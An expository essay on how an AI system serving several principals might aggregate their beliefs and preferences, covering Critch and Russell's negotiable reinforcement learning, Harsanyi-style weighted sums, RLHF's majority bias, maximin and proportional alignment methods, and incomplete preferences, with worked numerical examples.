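In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) turned the theorem into a working program and tested it on a simulated frozen lake, a grid of squares that an agent crosses one step at a time. The first principal wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed every move would succeed. The second wanted a different goal and believed the ice was slippery and each move had a 20 per cent chance of sending the agent to the wrong square.

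In one run, the ice was not slippery. The agent started towards the second principal's goal, but each successful move multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. After eight successes in a row, that weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards the first principal's goal.

In another run, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had given this a probability of zero, so their weight fell to zero, and no later evidence could have restored it. A principal who had allowed even a 1 per cent chance of slipping would have kept some weight. The rule is therefore harsh on people who express complete certainty, often without meaning it literally.

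Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing principal's expected reward at each step by simulating 100 continuations using that principal's beliefs. On the firm ice, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. On the slippery ice, the first principal's expected reward was already low after a single move. Desai and colleagues note that losing principals may be tempted to end the cooperation when their expected reward drops.

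These runs confirm that the program does what the theorem requires, but they can't show whether people would accept the results, because the principals were only sets of numbers and the researchers supplied their beliefs. One reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which published the work, doubted that real people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, because they often prefer a fairer one. The reviewer also thought people might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough.

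### Agreement based on contradictory beliefs

Alice and Bob both accept the bet only because they disagree about the chance that the cake is red. Alice prefers the bet to half the cake only if she puts that chance above two thirds, and Bob only if he puts it below one third. If they shared an estimate, at least one of them would rather have half the cake. If their utilities are comparable, the bet also lowers the total whatever the cake's color, since the winner gets 30 and the loser nothing, while splitting the cake gives them 40 in total.

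Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that unanimous agreement has no moral force when people reach it for incompatible reasons. He imagines a poor country considering a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens want it because they expect so much new trade that their country's old way of life will disappear, which they welcome. The rest want it because they expect only a little extra traffic, which will make life more convenient and leave the old ways intact.

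On Mongin's view, an outside body deciding whether to build the bridge needs reasons, and a preference alone is not one. The body has to look at the citizens' reasons, which conflict. Their agreement therefore doesn't settle the matter, although the bridge could still be a good idea on other grounds.

Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and help the poor. One group wants only the first effect and another wants only the second, but each accepts the whole package. Mongin thinks this agreement is spurious too. That seems to go too far, since people usually compromise by accepting a package for different reasons, and this view would give most compromises no weight.

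Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, avoid this problem by objecting only to conflicting beliefs. They compare two exchanges with identical arithmetic. In one, a person who prefers apples trades with a person who prefers bananas. In the other, two people bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks the chance is two-thirds, and the other thinks it is one-third. Both exchanges please everyone involved, but the two estimates can't both be right, unlike differing tastes, which can't be mistaken.

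They propose that a deal should count as an improvement only if there is some single belief under which everyone affected would still want it. The cake bet fails this test, but an investment can pass it even when the parties disagree. For example, a computer scientist gives her start-up a 90 per cent chance of success but can't risk a million dollars of her own. An investor gives it only a 30 per cent chance but will put up the money in return for half the profit. Both would accept the deal on either estimate, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

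This would be a useful check for a shared AI system, partly because the designer can apply it without knowing what the principals believe. The designer does need to know their utilities.

Critch and Russell instead ask what principals would agree to if each could get a separate system. A shared system that refuses every bet is less attractive to principals who want to bet. This is a good reply for two companies that understand the terms and can absorb a loss, but a much weaker one for a hospital system, where a patient could lose a claim to a bed because a relative made a bad prediction.

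### Pooling beliefs first

Economists have known since the 1970s that a system with one set of beliefs and one objective can't generally respect every unanimous preference of people who disagree about probabilities, unless it makes one of them a kind of dictator. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that the problem remains when the people and the planner have only vague beliefs. If each person cares about some choice that leaves everybody else indifferent, the planner must give someone a weight of zero unless there is a probability estimate that everyone considers most plausible. Even slightly different best guesses can be enough to force a zero weight.

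Critch and Russell's system avoids the problem because it judges each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs. The other solution is to disregard some unanimous preferences. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) require society to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when the members agree on all the relevant probabilities. Under this condition, society's probabilities must be a weighted combination of its members' probabilities, and its utility function must be a weighted sum of their utility functions.

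In one example, two men are considering a duel. Each gains 1 point if he wins, loses 5 if he is killed, and gets 0 if there is no duel. If each is 90 per cent sure of winning, each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points and wants to fight. Averaging their beliefs gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected score of −2, which is worse than not fighting.

A system can weight its principals' beliefs differently from their utilities. Suppose the robot starts with an equal average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs, then sees a red cake. By Bayes' rule, Alice's beliefs now count nine times as much as Bob's in the robot's predictions. Their interests still have equal weight, so the robot splits the cake. This arrangement is better than Critch and Russell's for most systems that serve the public, though Alice and Bob would both have preferred to bet.

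Averaging can go badly wrong when people have different information. Mongin imagines an urn in which 10 per cent of the balls are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. An observer asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning zero or two. Someone who has drawn a white ball will answer 10 per cent, because the number is even only if the other ball was white too. If both answer 10 per cent, the average is also 10 per cent, but both must have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even.

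*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same difficulty for Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition. People may agree on a probability only because each lacks information the others have, and the condition would then require society to follow their agreement even though the combined evidence contradicts it.

In Mongin's example, letting the two people hear each other's answers would solve the problem. Each would realise that the other had also drawn a white ball, and both would change their answer to 100 per cent. A system that can ask its principals for their evidence should do so before it averages anything.

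### Disagreement that discussion could resolve

Critch and Russell's theorem also assumes that this discussion has already happened, so Alice and Bob each know what the other believes and still don't want to change their minds. This is a demanding assumption, because Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same beliefs can't disagree if their current estimates are common knowledge between them, even if they have different evidence. A lasting disagreement must therefore come from different starting beliefs or from a failure to reason ideally.

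If Bob has seen the baker buy green colouring, Alice would do better to learn this than to bet against him. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for what he knows, but leaves open how a system should arrange such a trade. Without a trade, the rule could reward Bob for withholding useful evidence.

### When the losing principal wants to renegotiate

Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and would gain 20 points by persuading everyone to split it after all. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement works only if the principals remain willing to honour it after the bets are settled. The principals could make the agreement hard to change, but a company or country with enough power could still withdraw.

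The loss can also affect decisions unrelated to the bet, because the new weights apply to everything the system does afterwards. A manager who misjudged next year's demand would also have less say in how the office assistant schedules meetings. The manager accepted that risk in advance, but probably without foreseeing every decision it would affect.

Limiting how far the weights can move would reduce both problems. If neither principal's weight could reach twice the other's, the robot would split the cake whatever its colour. A looser limit would allow some bets while keeping Bob's interests from becoming negligible. Either limit can rule out plans that both principals would have chosen at the start, but that may be acceptable if it keeps the principal who loses a bet from leaving.

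## Why maximising a weighted sum can end up serving one side

A small change in weights can completely change what a principal gets. Suppose Ana has weight a, between 0 and 1, and Ben and Chloe split the remaining 1 − a equally. X scores a, Y scores 1 − a and Z scores 0.7 − 0.2a.

| Ana's weight | Choice | Ana gets | Ben and Chloe each get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | Y | 0 | 1 |
| Between 0.375 and 0.583 | Z | 0.5 | 0.7 |
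| Above 0.583 | X | 1 | 0 |

Raising Ana's weight from 0.1 to 0.37 does nothing for her, but raising it to 0.38 takes her from 0 to 0.5. Once her weight passes 0.583, Ben and Chloe each drop from 0.7 to 0. A weight of 0.37 therefore gives Ana none of what she wants, rather than 37 per cent of it.

### Why weighted sums favour extremes

On the plot of Ana's utility against Ben's, maximising a weighted sum means sliding one of the sum's straight contour lines outwards until it is about to leave the triangle XYZ. The last point the line touches is a corner, unless the line is parallel to an edge. Changing the weights tilts the line, but the choice stays at the same corner until it jumps to another.

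Some compromises lose whatever the weights are. Suppose Alice and Bob have three options, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) to them. With a weight of w for Alice and 1 − w for Bob, the options score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so the compromise never wins, even though it is Pareto-optimal among the three options.

A weighted sum can select Z because Ben and Chloe each value it at 0.7. If they both valued it below 0.5, no weights would select it. Risk aversion raises the utility of a middling option like Z, so it can lead a weighted sum to select a compromise that it would otherwise reject.

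If lotteries are acceptable, Alice and Bob have little reason to regret losing the compromise. A coin toss between their favourite options gives each of them an expected 5 points, and both prefer that to the compromise's 4. But maximising the weighted sum gives no reason to toss the coin. With equal weights, the toss scores 5, the same as always choosing Alice's favourite. With weights of 0.51 for Alice and 0.49 for Bob, the toss still scores 5 but Alice's favourite scores 5.1, so Alice always gets her favourite.

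### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi that a weighted sum assigns no value to fair chances, such as a coin toss for a hospital bed that two patients need equally. Anyone who agrees has to reject the expected utility axioms for groups, because those axioms imply that a lottery between two equally good options is exactly as good as either one.

In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) defends judging choices by their final results. However the coin lands, one patient has the bed and the other doesn't, just as if nobody had tossed it. Fleurbaey examines a rule that gives each possible result an "equal-equivalent", the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of these levels. One way to find the equal-equivalent is to average the square roots of people's utilities and square the answer.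 A result of 10 and 0 is then worth 2.5, so the toss between Alice's and Bob's favourites is also worth 2.5, and the rule ranks it below the compromise, which is worth 4.

Another reply keeps Harsanyi's framework but changes what counts as an outcome. Karni's *Social welfare functions and fairness* (1996) includes the fairness of the procedure in the description of each outcome. Losing a fair toss can then be better than losing because the hospital chose someone else. If losing a fair toss were worth 0.1 to the patient instead of 0, the toss would have a total value of 1.1, more than giving either patient the bed outright. This answers Diamond's objection without giving up any axioms, but the designer has to estimate how much people value the procedure.

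Rules that favour fair outcomes violate the Pareto condition for gambles. That condition makes the group indifferent between the toss and a certain 5 points each, as the forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* explains with a similar example.

For engineers, this dispute is about which calculation to do first. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) describes both orders. A system can score the fairness of each possible result and then average the scores, which makes the toss worth 2.5. Or it can average each person's results and then score the fairness of those averages, which makes the toss worth 5. The paper recommends the first method when a single run matters most, and the second when the system acts repeatedly and its benefits accumulate.

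This is a sensible distinction. An office assistant that settles hundreds of small conflicts by coin toss will give each side about half of what it wants, whereas a single decision about somebody's housing will not average out. Diamond's example is also unusual because two patients can't share the bed, so a fair chance is the most the loser can get. A chance is a much poorer substitute when a tolerable compromise exists.

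### How training can favour a narrow majority

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, can magnify a narrow majority. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward model that gives higher scores to the responses people tend to choose. The chatbot then learns to produce responses with high scores.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two groups of almost equal size that prefer different responses. If 51 per cent of people prefer the first response and 49 per cent the second, the reward model scores the first only 0.04 higher, but a chatbot that maximises the score will always choose it. If two people in every hundred changed sides, the chatbot would always choose the second. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) gives the same result. It looks for a way of responding that no alternative beats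 more than half the time, which here means always choosing the response that 51 per cent prefer.

This result assumes there is no penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. Developers usually add one, which makes the jump less abrupt. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) uses a standard formula in which the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score ÷ strength of the penalty), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the original chatbot gave both responses equally often, a penalty of strength 1 would produce the majority's response 51 per cent of the time. A strength of 0.1 would raise this to 60 per cent, and 0.01 to 98 per cent. The minority's share therefore depends on the strength of the penalty, which developers may have chosen for other reasons.

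### Responding in proportion to the population

Kim, Zhang and colleagues propose an axiom called population-proportional alignment. For each response, we divide the probability that the chatbot gives it by the share of people who rank it first. The axiom requires every ratio to be at least some positive number α, and an α of 1 means exact proportionality. In the example above, the minority's ratio is 0 ÷ 0.49 = 0, so RLHF fails the axiom however small α is. The axiom uses only people's first choices, so it doesn't account for how they feel about the other responses.

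The algorithm finds the comparison in which each option does worst. The share of people who choose the option in that comparison is an upper limit on the share who rank it first, because anyone who ranks it first would choose it in every comparison. The algorithm then gives each option a probability in proportion to its limit. For X, Y and Z, the limits are one third, two thirds and one third, so the probabilities are 25, 50 and 25 per cent. X and Y both have a ratio of 0.75. Z gets a quarter of the probability even though no one ranks it first.

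The algorithm can't do better here because different populations can produce identical comparisons. Suppose three other people rank the options Y, Z, X; Z, Y, X; and X, Y, Z. Two of the three prefer Y to Z, two prefer Y to X, and two prefer Z to X, just as with Ana, Ben and Chloe. We can't tell from these percentages alone which group we have, yet exact proportionality would choose each option a third of the time for the new group, while for Ana, Ben and Chloe it would choose X a third of the time and Y the rest.

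With M options, no algorithm that uses only such percentages can guarantee an α above 2/M. If every comparison is an even split, the percentages give no basis for favouring any option, yet half the population may rank the same option first and the other half last. Giving that option a probability of 1/M leaves its supporters with a ratio of 2/M, which is 0.1 with 20 options. Asking people for their favourite would solve the problem when there are three options, but it isn't practical for all the answers a chatbot could write.

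The researchers compared their algorithm with RLHF on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They also compared it with direct preference optimisation, a simpler relative of RLHF, by fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on simulated preferences about colours, expertise and writing style. The win rate is how often people prefer the trained system's choice to a random film or, in the language model test, to the original model's answer.

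| Task | Win rate, ordinary training | Lowest ratio, ordinary training | Win rate, proportional algorithm | Lowest ratio, proportional algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 78% | 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
| Colours | 86% | 0.00 | 62% | 0.09 |
| Expertise | 77% | 0.13 | 76% | 0.14 |
| Writing style | 85% | 0.38 | 84% | 0.50 |

On the film task, the algorithm gave every group at least about half of its proportional share, but the win rate fell by 18 percentage points. The language model results were less impressive, as at least one colour still got less than a tenth of its share and the difference on expertise was negligible. Kim, Zhang and colleagues partly blame noise from the model they used to classify the answers. They also provide a setting that moves the algorithm gradually towards majority rule. Some such choice is unavoidable because no rule can both satisfy their axiom and always pick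 an option that beats every other by majority vote.

### Welfare functions that favour compromises

A concave social welfare function can favour compromises because an extra point counts for less when it goes to someone who already has a lot. Its contour lines are curved, so they can touch the set of available outcomes at a compromise that the straight contour lines of a weighted sum would miss.

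Power means work this way, and Pardeshi and colleagues try to infer them from past decisions. They range from the plain sum (p = 1) through the Nash product to maximin, which counts only the worst-off person. With equal weights on the 0-to-1 scale, Y wins when p is 1, but Z wins when p is below about 0.88. Alice and Bob's compromise wins when p is below about 0.76, provided that the system scores each result before averaging. Bargaining theory supports the Nash product for other reasons. The product also limits the influence of people with very large utilities (*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, 2025).

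Another concave function, the generalised Gini welfare function, assigns weights to ranks, from worst-off to best-off, instead of to particular people. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it. Suppose the worst-off person has a weight of 3, the next 2 and the best-off 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, X scores 1, Y scores 3 and Z scores 3.6. Ana has the largest weight under Y and Z, where she does worst, and the smallest under X. This is a good way to protect whoever does worst without deciding in advance who that will be.

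The drawback of these functions is that somebody has to choose how concave they should be. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), such methods reduce one group's dominance, but their behaviour depends strongly on the function. Kim, Moondra and colleagues warn that small changes in p can lead to very different policies, so the jumps can return when p changes.

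An alternative to choosing p is to compute a small portfolio of policies so that, for every p, at least one policy comes close to the best available score. One test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends mothers automated health messages and has health workers phone a limited number of them each week. A single policy achieved at least 92 per cent of the best score for every p, and a portfolio of three achieved 98 per cent. In a simulated taxi service, one policy achieved 66 per cent and a portfolio of three achieved 97 per cent.

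A short list like this is much easier for a charity's staff to discuss than a value of p. But two policies with nearly the same score can favour different people. The ARMMAN portfolios contained policies that treated age and education groups quite differently, and the staff would still have to choose between them.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied maximin to chatbot training. They first proved that a single reward model fits a group worse when the group's preferences are more distinctive and its share of the data is smaller. In an experiment with simulated users, a reward model trained on two groups of equal size predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72 per cent of its choices but only 42 per cent of the second group's,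 which is worse than random guessing.

The method sorts people into groups by assigning each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices. It then refits the models and repeats the process until the groups stop changing. At each step of the chatbot's training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the chatbot in that group's favour.

In a small test with the language model GPT-2, 80 per cent of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. In larger tests with Tulu2-7B, the new method's answers for the second group beat the original model's 56 to 60 per cent of the time on three datasets. With ordinary RLHF, the figure was about 45 per cent when that group was a small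 minority and 52 to 54 per cent when the groups were equal.

The comparison with equal groups is probably fairer, because the new method also seems to have trained on equal groups. GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the answers. The GPT-2 test also involved little conflict, since a review can easily be both positive and short. When one group's gain is the other's loss, maximin has to make one of them worse off.

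That loss can be very large. Under maximin, raising one person in a thousand from 0.50 to 0.51 would justify lowering the other 999 from 0.90 to 0.52. Maximin also requires knowing who is worst off, which comparisons between responses do not show. Adding 5 to all of a group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged but may mean it no longer has the lowest reward. Xiong and Singh deal with this by assuming that everyone's rewards have the same known average under some baseline policy, which amounts to a judgement about how well off the groups are to begin with.

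Xiong and Singh also found a way to train for concave objectives that takes less computation. They define a target as the set of all combinations of rewards that are good enough, then measure how far the current policy is from it. The direction to the nearest point in the target determines the weights. The algorithm maximises the weighted sum, measures again and repeats with new weights. A series of ordinary weighted sums can therefore reach a compromise that one fixed set of weights would miss. Once a developer has a model trained for each separate goal, changing the weights or p requires almost no further training.

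Experiments with the method used Llama 2 7B and rewards for being harmless, helpful and humorous. The same calculation works when each reward represents a group of people instead of a quality of the response. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness and p at 0.5, the method finished 0.015 from the target, compared with 0.078 and 0.103 for two methods that use fixed weighted sums. Its advantage was much smaller on harmlessness and humour, where it finished 0.720 from the target and the better of the other two finished 0.723 away.

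The results against maximin training were mixed. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two rewards was 0.034 with the new method and −0.135 with maximin training, but on harmlessness and humour, maximin training did better, by 1.146 to 1.097. When two groups with different requirements shared the model, the new method came closer to satisfying both in seven of ten tests. It does not always find a fairer result, so its clearest advantage is that it avoids retraining.

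### Guarantees and random dictatorship

A designer can also keep the weighted sum but guarantee everyone a minimum. If Ana, Ben and Chloe must each expect at least 0.4, the best lottery has a 20 per cent chance of Y and an 80 per cent chance of Z. Ana then gets exactly 0.4, because the weighted sum still decides how much anyone gets above the minimum. The minimum also has to be achievable. No lottery can give all three people 0.6, so a system with that minimum would need a fallback.

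Random dictatorship draws one principal at random, with chances equal to the weights, and does what that principal prefers. As Kim, Zhang and colleagues point out, it satisfies their proportionality axiom exactly. It doesn't require measuring preferences on a common scale, and raising Ana's weight from 0.37 to 0.38 raises the chance of her favourite option by one percentage point. But only the chances change gradually with the weights. Each decision still gives one person everything they want, so the method won't satisfy someone who thinks the outcome itself must be fair.

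The table applies these rules to Ana, Ben and Chloe with equal weights on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Rule | Result | Ana expects | Ben and Chloe each expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Y | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum with a minimum of 0.4 | 20% Y, 80% Z | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Nash product | Z | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Maximin | 17% X, 83% Z | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Random dictatorship | 33% X, 67% Y | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Proportional algorithm | 25% X, 50% Y, 25% Z | 0.38 | 0.68 |

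### Different answers for different users

A chatbot often does not need to compromise, because it can give each person a different answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values its preferred response at 1 and the other at 0. If everyone gets the same response, or the same lottery over responses, average utility is 0.5. If the chatbot can tell the types apart and gives each its preferred response, average utility is 1.

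Their algorithm learns from one comparison per user and serves many overlapping groups at once, so a user can belong to both the group of nurses and the group of people under 30. It aims to do nearly as well for every group as the best single lottery for that group. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the best lottery for the worst-served group was on average 1.08 times as good as what the algorithm gave it. The ratio was 1.28 with NLHF, which serves everyone the same lottery.

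This is a substantial improvement, but the developer has to know which groups users belong to, and small groups need much more data. Personalisation can also turn into stereotyping. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether models that use explicit groups are accurate within each group and whether they exaggerate stereotypes about it.

A chatbot that offers several answers doesn't have to guess who the user is. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) proves that a chatbot can choose k answers so that, whatever single answer a rival gives, a randomly chosen user will like at least one of the k as much with probability at least k/(k + 1). That is two thirds with two answers and 90 per cent with nine, and no method can guarantee more in general.

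Standard training can produce a chatbot that always gives the answer preferred by 51 per cent of people, even when someone asks for a second option. If it chose between the two answers at random each time, two attempts would include any given user's favourite 75 per cent of the time. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe a way to preserve this variety by training several reward models at once, so that the share of models that score each answer highest matches the share of people who prefer it. A system can then choose a model at random or show answers based on several of them.

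### Decisions that everyone has to share

Giving each person a separate answer doesn't help when satisfying one takes something away from another. ARMMAN's health workers can make a limited number of calls, so a call to one mother uses time that another could have had. A team meeting can have only one time, and a hospital bed only one patient. Even a private answer can affect people who never read it, such as a neighbour whom the user wants help harming.

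When a shared decision comes up repeatedly, the principals can take turns. Alice and Bob would average 5 points each by alternating between their favourite options, more than they would get by choosing the compromise every time. Ana, Ben and Chloe would do worse by taking turns. With X one week in three and Y the other two, Ana would average 0.33 and the others 0.67, while Z gives Ana 0.5 and the others 0.7 every week.

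## Values that resist being traded off at any fixed rate

Nearly all the rules so far need exact numbers for how much each person values an option or how much each person counts. Sometimes nobody can supply them. A person may have no settled view of how much political freedom is worth in money. A designer may be confident that Ana's weight should be between 0.3 and 0.5 but have no argument for 0.37 over 0.38, even though the choice switches from Y to Z at 0.375. The designer can work with a set of utility functions or a range of weights instead of inventing a number. The resulting ranking leaves some pairs of options unranked, so the system also needs a rule for what to do when it faces such a pair.

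### Preferences with gaps

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a materially secure country without political freedoms. They may prefer neither country, yet not be indifferent between them. If they were exactly indifferent, an extra $100 a year would persuade them to move, but it probably wouldn't.

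Raz's choice between legal and musical careers has the same structure. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls this reasoning the small-improvement argument: if neither A nor B is better than the other, and a slightly improved A is still not better than B, then A and B can't be equally good.

Philosophers disagree about what relation is left. Chang thinks A and B are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Mozart is clearly more creative than some bad sculptor, and a series of slightly better sculptors connects that sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang holds that one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. A critic could reply that small steps add up, just as losing one hair at a time eventually makes someone bald.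 Gustafsson (2013) objects to the small-improvement argument itself, because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate, with no fact about which option is better. Others think one option is better and we don't know which.

A designer doesn't have to settle this debate to see that a single utility function would be too precise. The debate matters more for what the system does next, since more information could resolve a choice that is hard only because the person knows too little, but may never resolve one between options that are on a par.

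We can represent the undecided emigrant with two utility functions. One emphasises freedom and assigns 8 points to staying and 4 to moving. The other emphasises security and assigns 4 to staying and 8 to moving. The emigrant prefers an option only if it scores higher on both functions, so they have no preference here. A small raise might add 1 point to moving on both functions. The emigrant would then prefer moving with the raise to moving without it, but still wouldn't prefer it to staying.

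This representation allows clear preferences between gambles even when their results are hard to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle from Caspar Hare, which we can adapt to the emigrant. In one plan, a coin toss decides whether they stay or move, and they get a 1-point bonus either way. In the other, the same toss leads to the opposite result, with no bonus. However the coin lands, they can't rank the two results. But the plan with the bonus scores 7 points on both utility functions, and the other plan scores 6. Hare agrees that they should choose the plan with the bonus.

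### Harsanyi's theorem without complete preferences

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends Harsanyi's result to people and groups who may be unable to rank some pairs of lotteries but otherwise satisfy the usual expected utility axioms. Each person then has a set of utility functions, and so does the group.

If the group ranks p at least as high as q whenever every member does, then each utility function in the group's set has the form

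w1·u1 + w2·u2 + … + wn·un

plus a constant. Here u1 is any one of the first person's utility functions, u2 is any one of the second person's, and so on. No weight can be negative. The weights and the choice of functions can both vary within the group's set. The result needs a technical condition, which holds if, for example, a finite number of functions is enough to describe each person's preferences.

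Suppose Ana can't say exactly how good Z is. On the 0-to-1 scale, she values X at 1, Y at 0 and Z at anything from 0.3 to 0.7. With equal weights, X totals 1, Y totals 2 and Z totals anything from 1.7 to 2.1. The group can reject X but can't rank Y against Z, even though its weights are exact. Ana might instead know exactly how much she values Z, while the system lacks the data to tell. This is the usual case for a system that infers preferences from behaviour, and Danan and colleagues point out that their theorem covers it too.

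A group can also be more decisive than its members. The theorem would let a designer keep only the value of 0.7 for Ana, choose Z and ignore her doubts. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) adds a principle that prevents this. If no member considers p at least as good as q, the group must not either. Suppose some citizens think policy A is better than policy B and the rest can't compare them. The ordinary Pareto condition doesn't apply, because not everyone ranks A at least as high as B. But nobody thinks B is at least as good as A, so the new principle doesn't allow the group to think so.

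Kurata and Nakamura prove that the group's set must then include a weighted sum for every combination of its members' utility functions. The designer would need a sum that values Z at 0.3 for Ana as well as one that values it at 0.7. If all members have the same set, the two principles together require the group to adopt that set. The proof assumes there are two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way on all their utility functions. X, Y and Z contain no such pair, so we would have to add an outcome that is worse for everybody, such as a system failure.

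These are sensible limits on false confidence, but they don't protect Ana from being ignored altogether, because both theorems allow weights of zero. If Ben has no doubts, a group that copied his preferences would satisfy both principles.

### When only a range of weights is justified

Even if each person has exact utilities, we may be able to compare those utilities between people only roughly. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had concentrated on two extremes, in which people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. He developed a continuum of assumptions between them.

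In an example from Sen (1999), we can be confident that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't compare their utilities exactly. Suppose Nero gained 100 points and 10,000 Romans lost 1 point each. The fire would increase the weighted total only if Nero's weight were more than 100 times each Roman's. Anyone who rejects a ratio that high can condemn the fire without choosing an exact ratio.

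Suppose the designer can justify any weight for Ana from 0.3 to 0.5, with Ben and Chloe splitting the rest equally. This range would suit a designer who finds it reasonable either to weight each person equally, which gives Ana one third, or to weight each group equally, which gives her one half.

| Ana's weight | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

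Scores change linearly with the weight, so we only have to check the two ends of the range to see whether one option always beats another. Z beats X at both ends, which rules out X. Y beats Z at 0.3 and loses to it at 0.5, so both remain permissible. The Pareto test doesn't rule out any of the three.

The range still must be justified. If its upper end were 0.6, X would be permissible too, because X beats Z once Ana's weight passes 0.583. But people who would never agree on a single weight may agree on a range, and Sen argues that decisions often need only limited comparability.

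### Choosing between the options that remain

The simplest rule is to choose either Y or Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Sen the view that a choice is justified if no alternative is better. Chang would accept this if the options were on a par but not if they were incomparable. In a shared system, though, the choice matters a great deal to Ana, who gets nothing from Y and 0.5 from Z. If the designers don't specify how to choose, some accidental feature of the software may always favour one side. Tossing a coin would prevent that and give Ana an expected 0.25 and the others 0.85 each.

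Another rule picks the option whose largest regret across the range of weights is smallest. An option's regret at a given weight is how far its score falls short of the best score at that weight. Z falls short by at most 0.06, when Ana's weight is 0.3. Y falls short by up to 0.10, when her weight is 0.5, and X by up to 0.40. The rule therefore picks Z.

This rule can also select compromises that no weighted sum would choose. Alice and Bob's options were worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If Alice's weight can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, each person's favourite could fall short of the best option by 4 points, but the compromise falls short by at most 3. A coin toss between the favourites would do better, falling short by at most 2.

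But the regrets depend on how we write the weights. The figures for Ana, Ben and Chloe assume that the weights always add up to 1. If we instead fix Ana's weight at 1 and let the other weights vary in the same proportions, Y and Z both have a largest regret of 0.2, so the rule no longer favours Z, even though nothing about the principals has changed. The choice also depends on the ends of the range. If Ana's weight could be as low as 0.2, with the weights again adding up to 1, the rule would pick Y.

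A more cautious system could keep the status quo unless some alternative were better throughout the range. It would switch from X to Z, but would stay with Y or Z if it started there. This makes behaviour predictable and prevents pointless switching, but it gives a lasting advantage to whoever set the starting point.

Asking is often better, and the system only needs to know whether Ana's weight should be above or below 0.375. Ana would say above, and Ben and Chloe would say below, so somebody has to decide whose answer counts.

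Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, lists several possible responses, including asking, doing nothing, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action. Searching can resolve the problem completely if it finds, for example, an option worth 0.4 to Ana and 0.9 to each of the others, which would beat both Y and Z at every weight in the range. Eckersley acknowledges that none of the responses is ideal and that the right one depends on the application.

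### Paralysis and exploitation

Some philosophers think that if incomparable options were common, people could rarely justify their choices. For an AI system, how often options are incomparable depends on the range. A range from 0.3 to 0.5 leaves two of the three options, while a range from 0.4 to 0.5 leaves only Z. Even with a wide range, the system can act if it has a rule for choosing among the options that remain. Designers may treat doing nothing as neutral even when delay harms somebody.

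A more technical objection is that a system with gaps could make a series of permissible choices that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose it starts with Z and accepts an offer to switch to Y. Somebody then offers it a slightly worse version of Z, worth 0.48 to Ana and 0.68 to each of the others. Neither Y nor this new option beats the other throughout the range, so the system may switch again. All three people now have less than they started with, and more offers like these could leave them even worse off.

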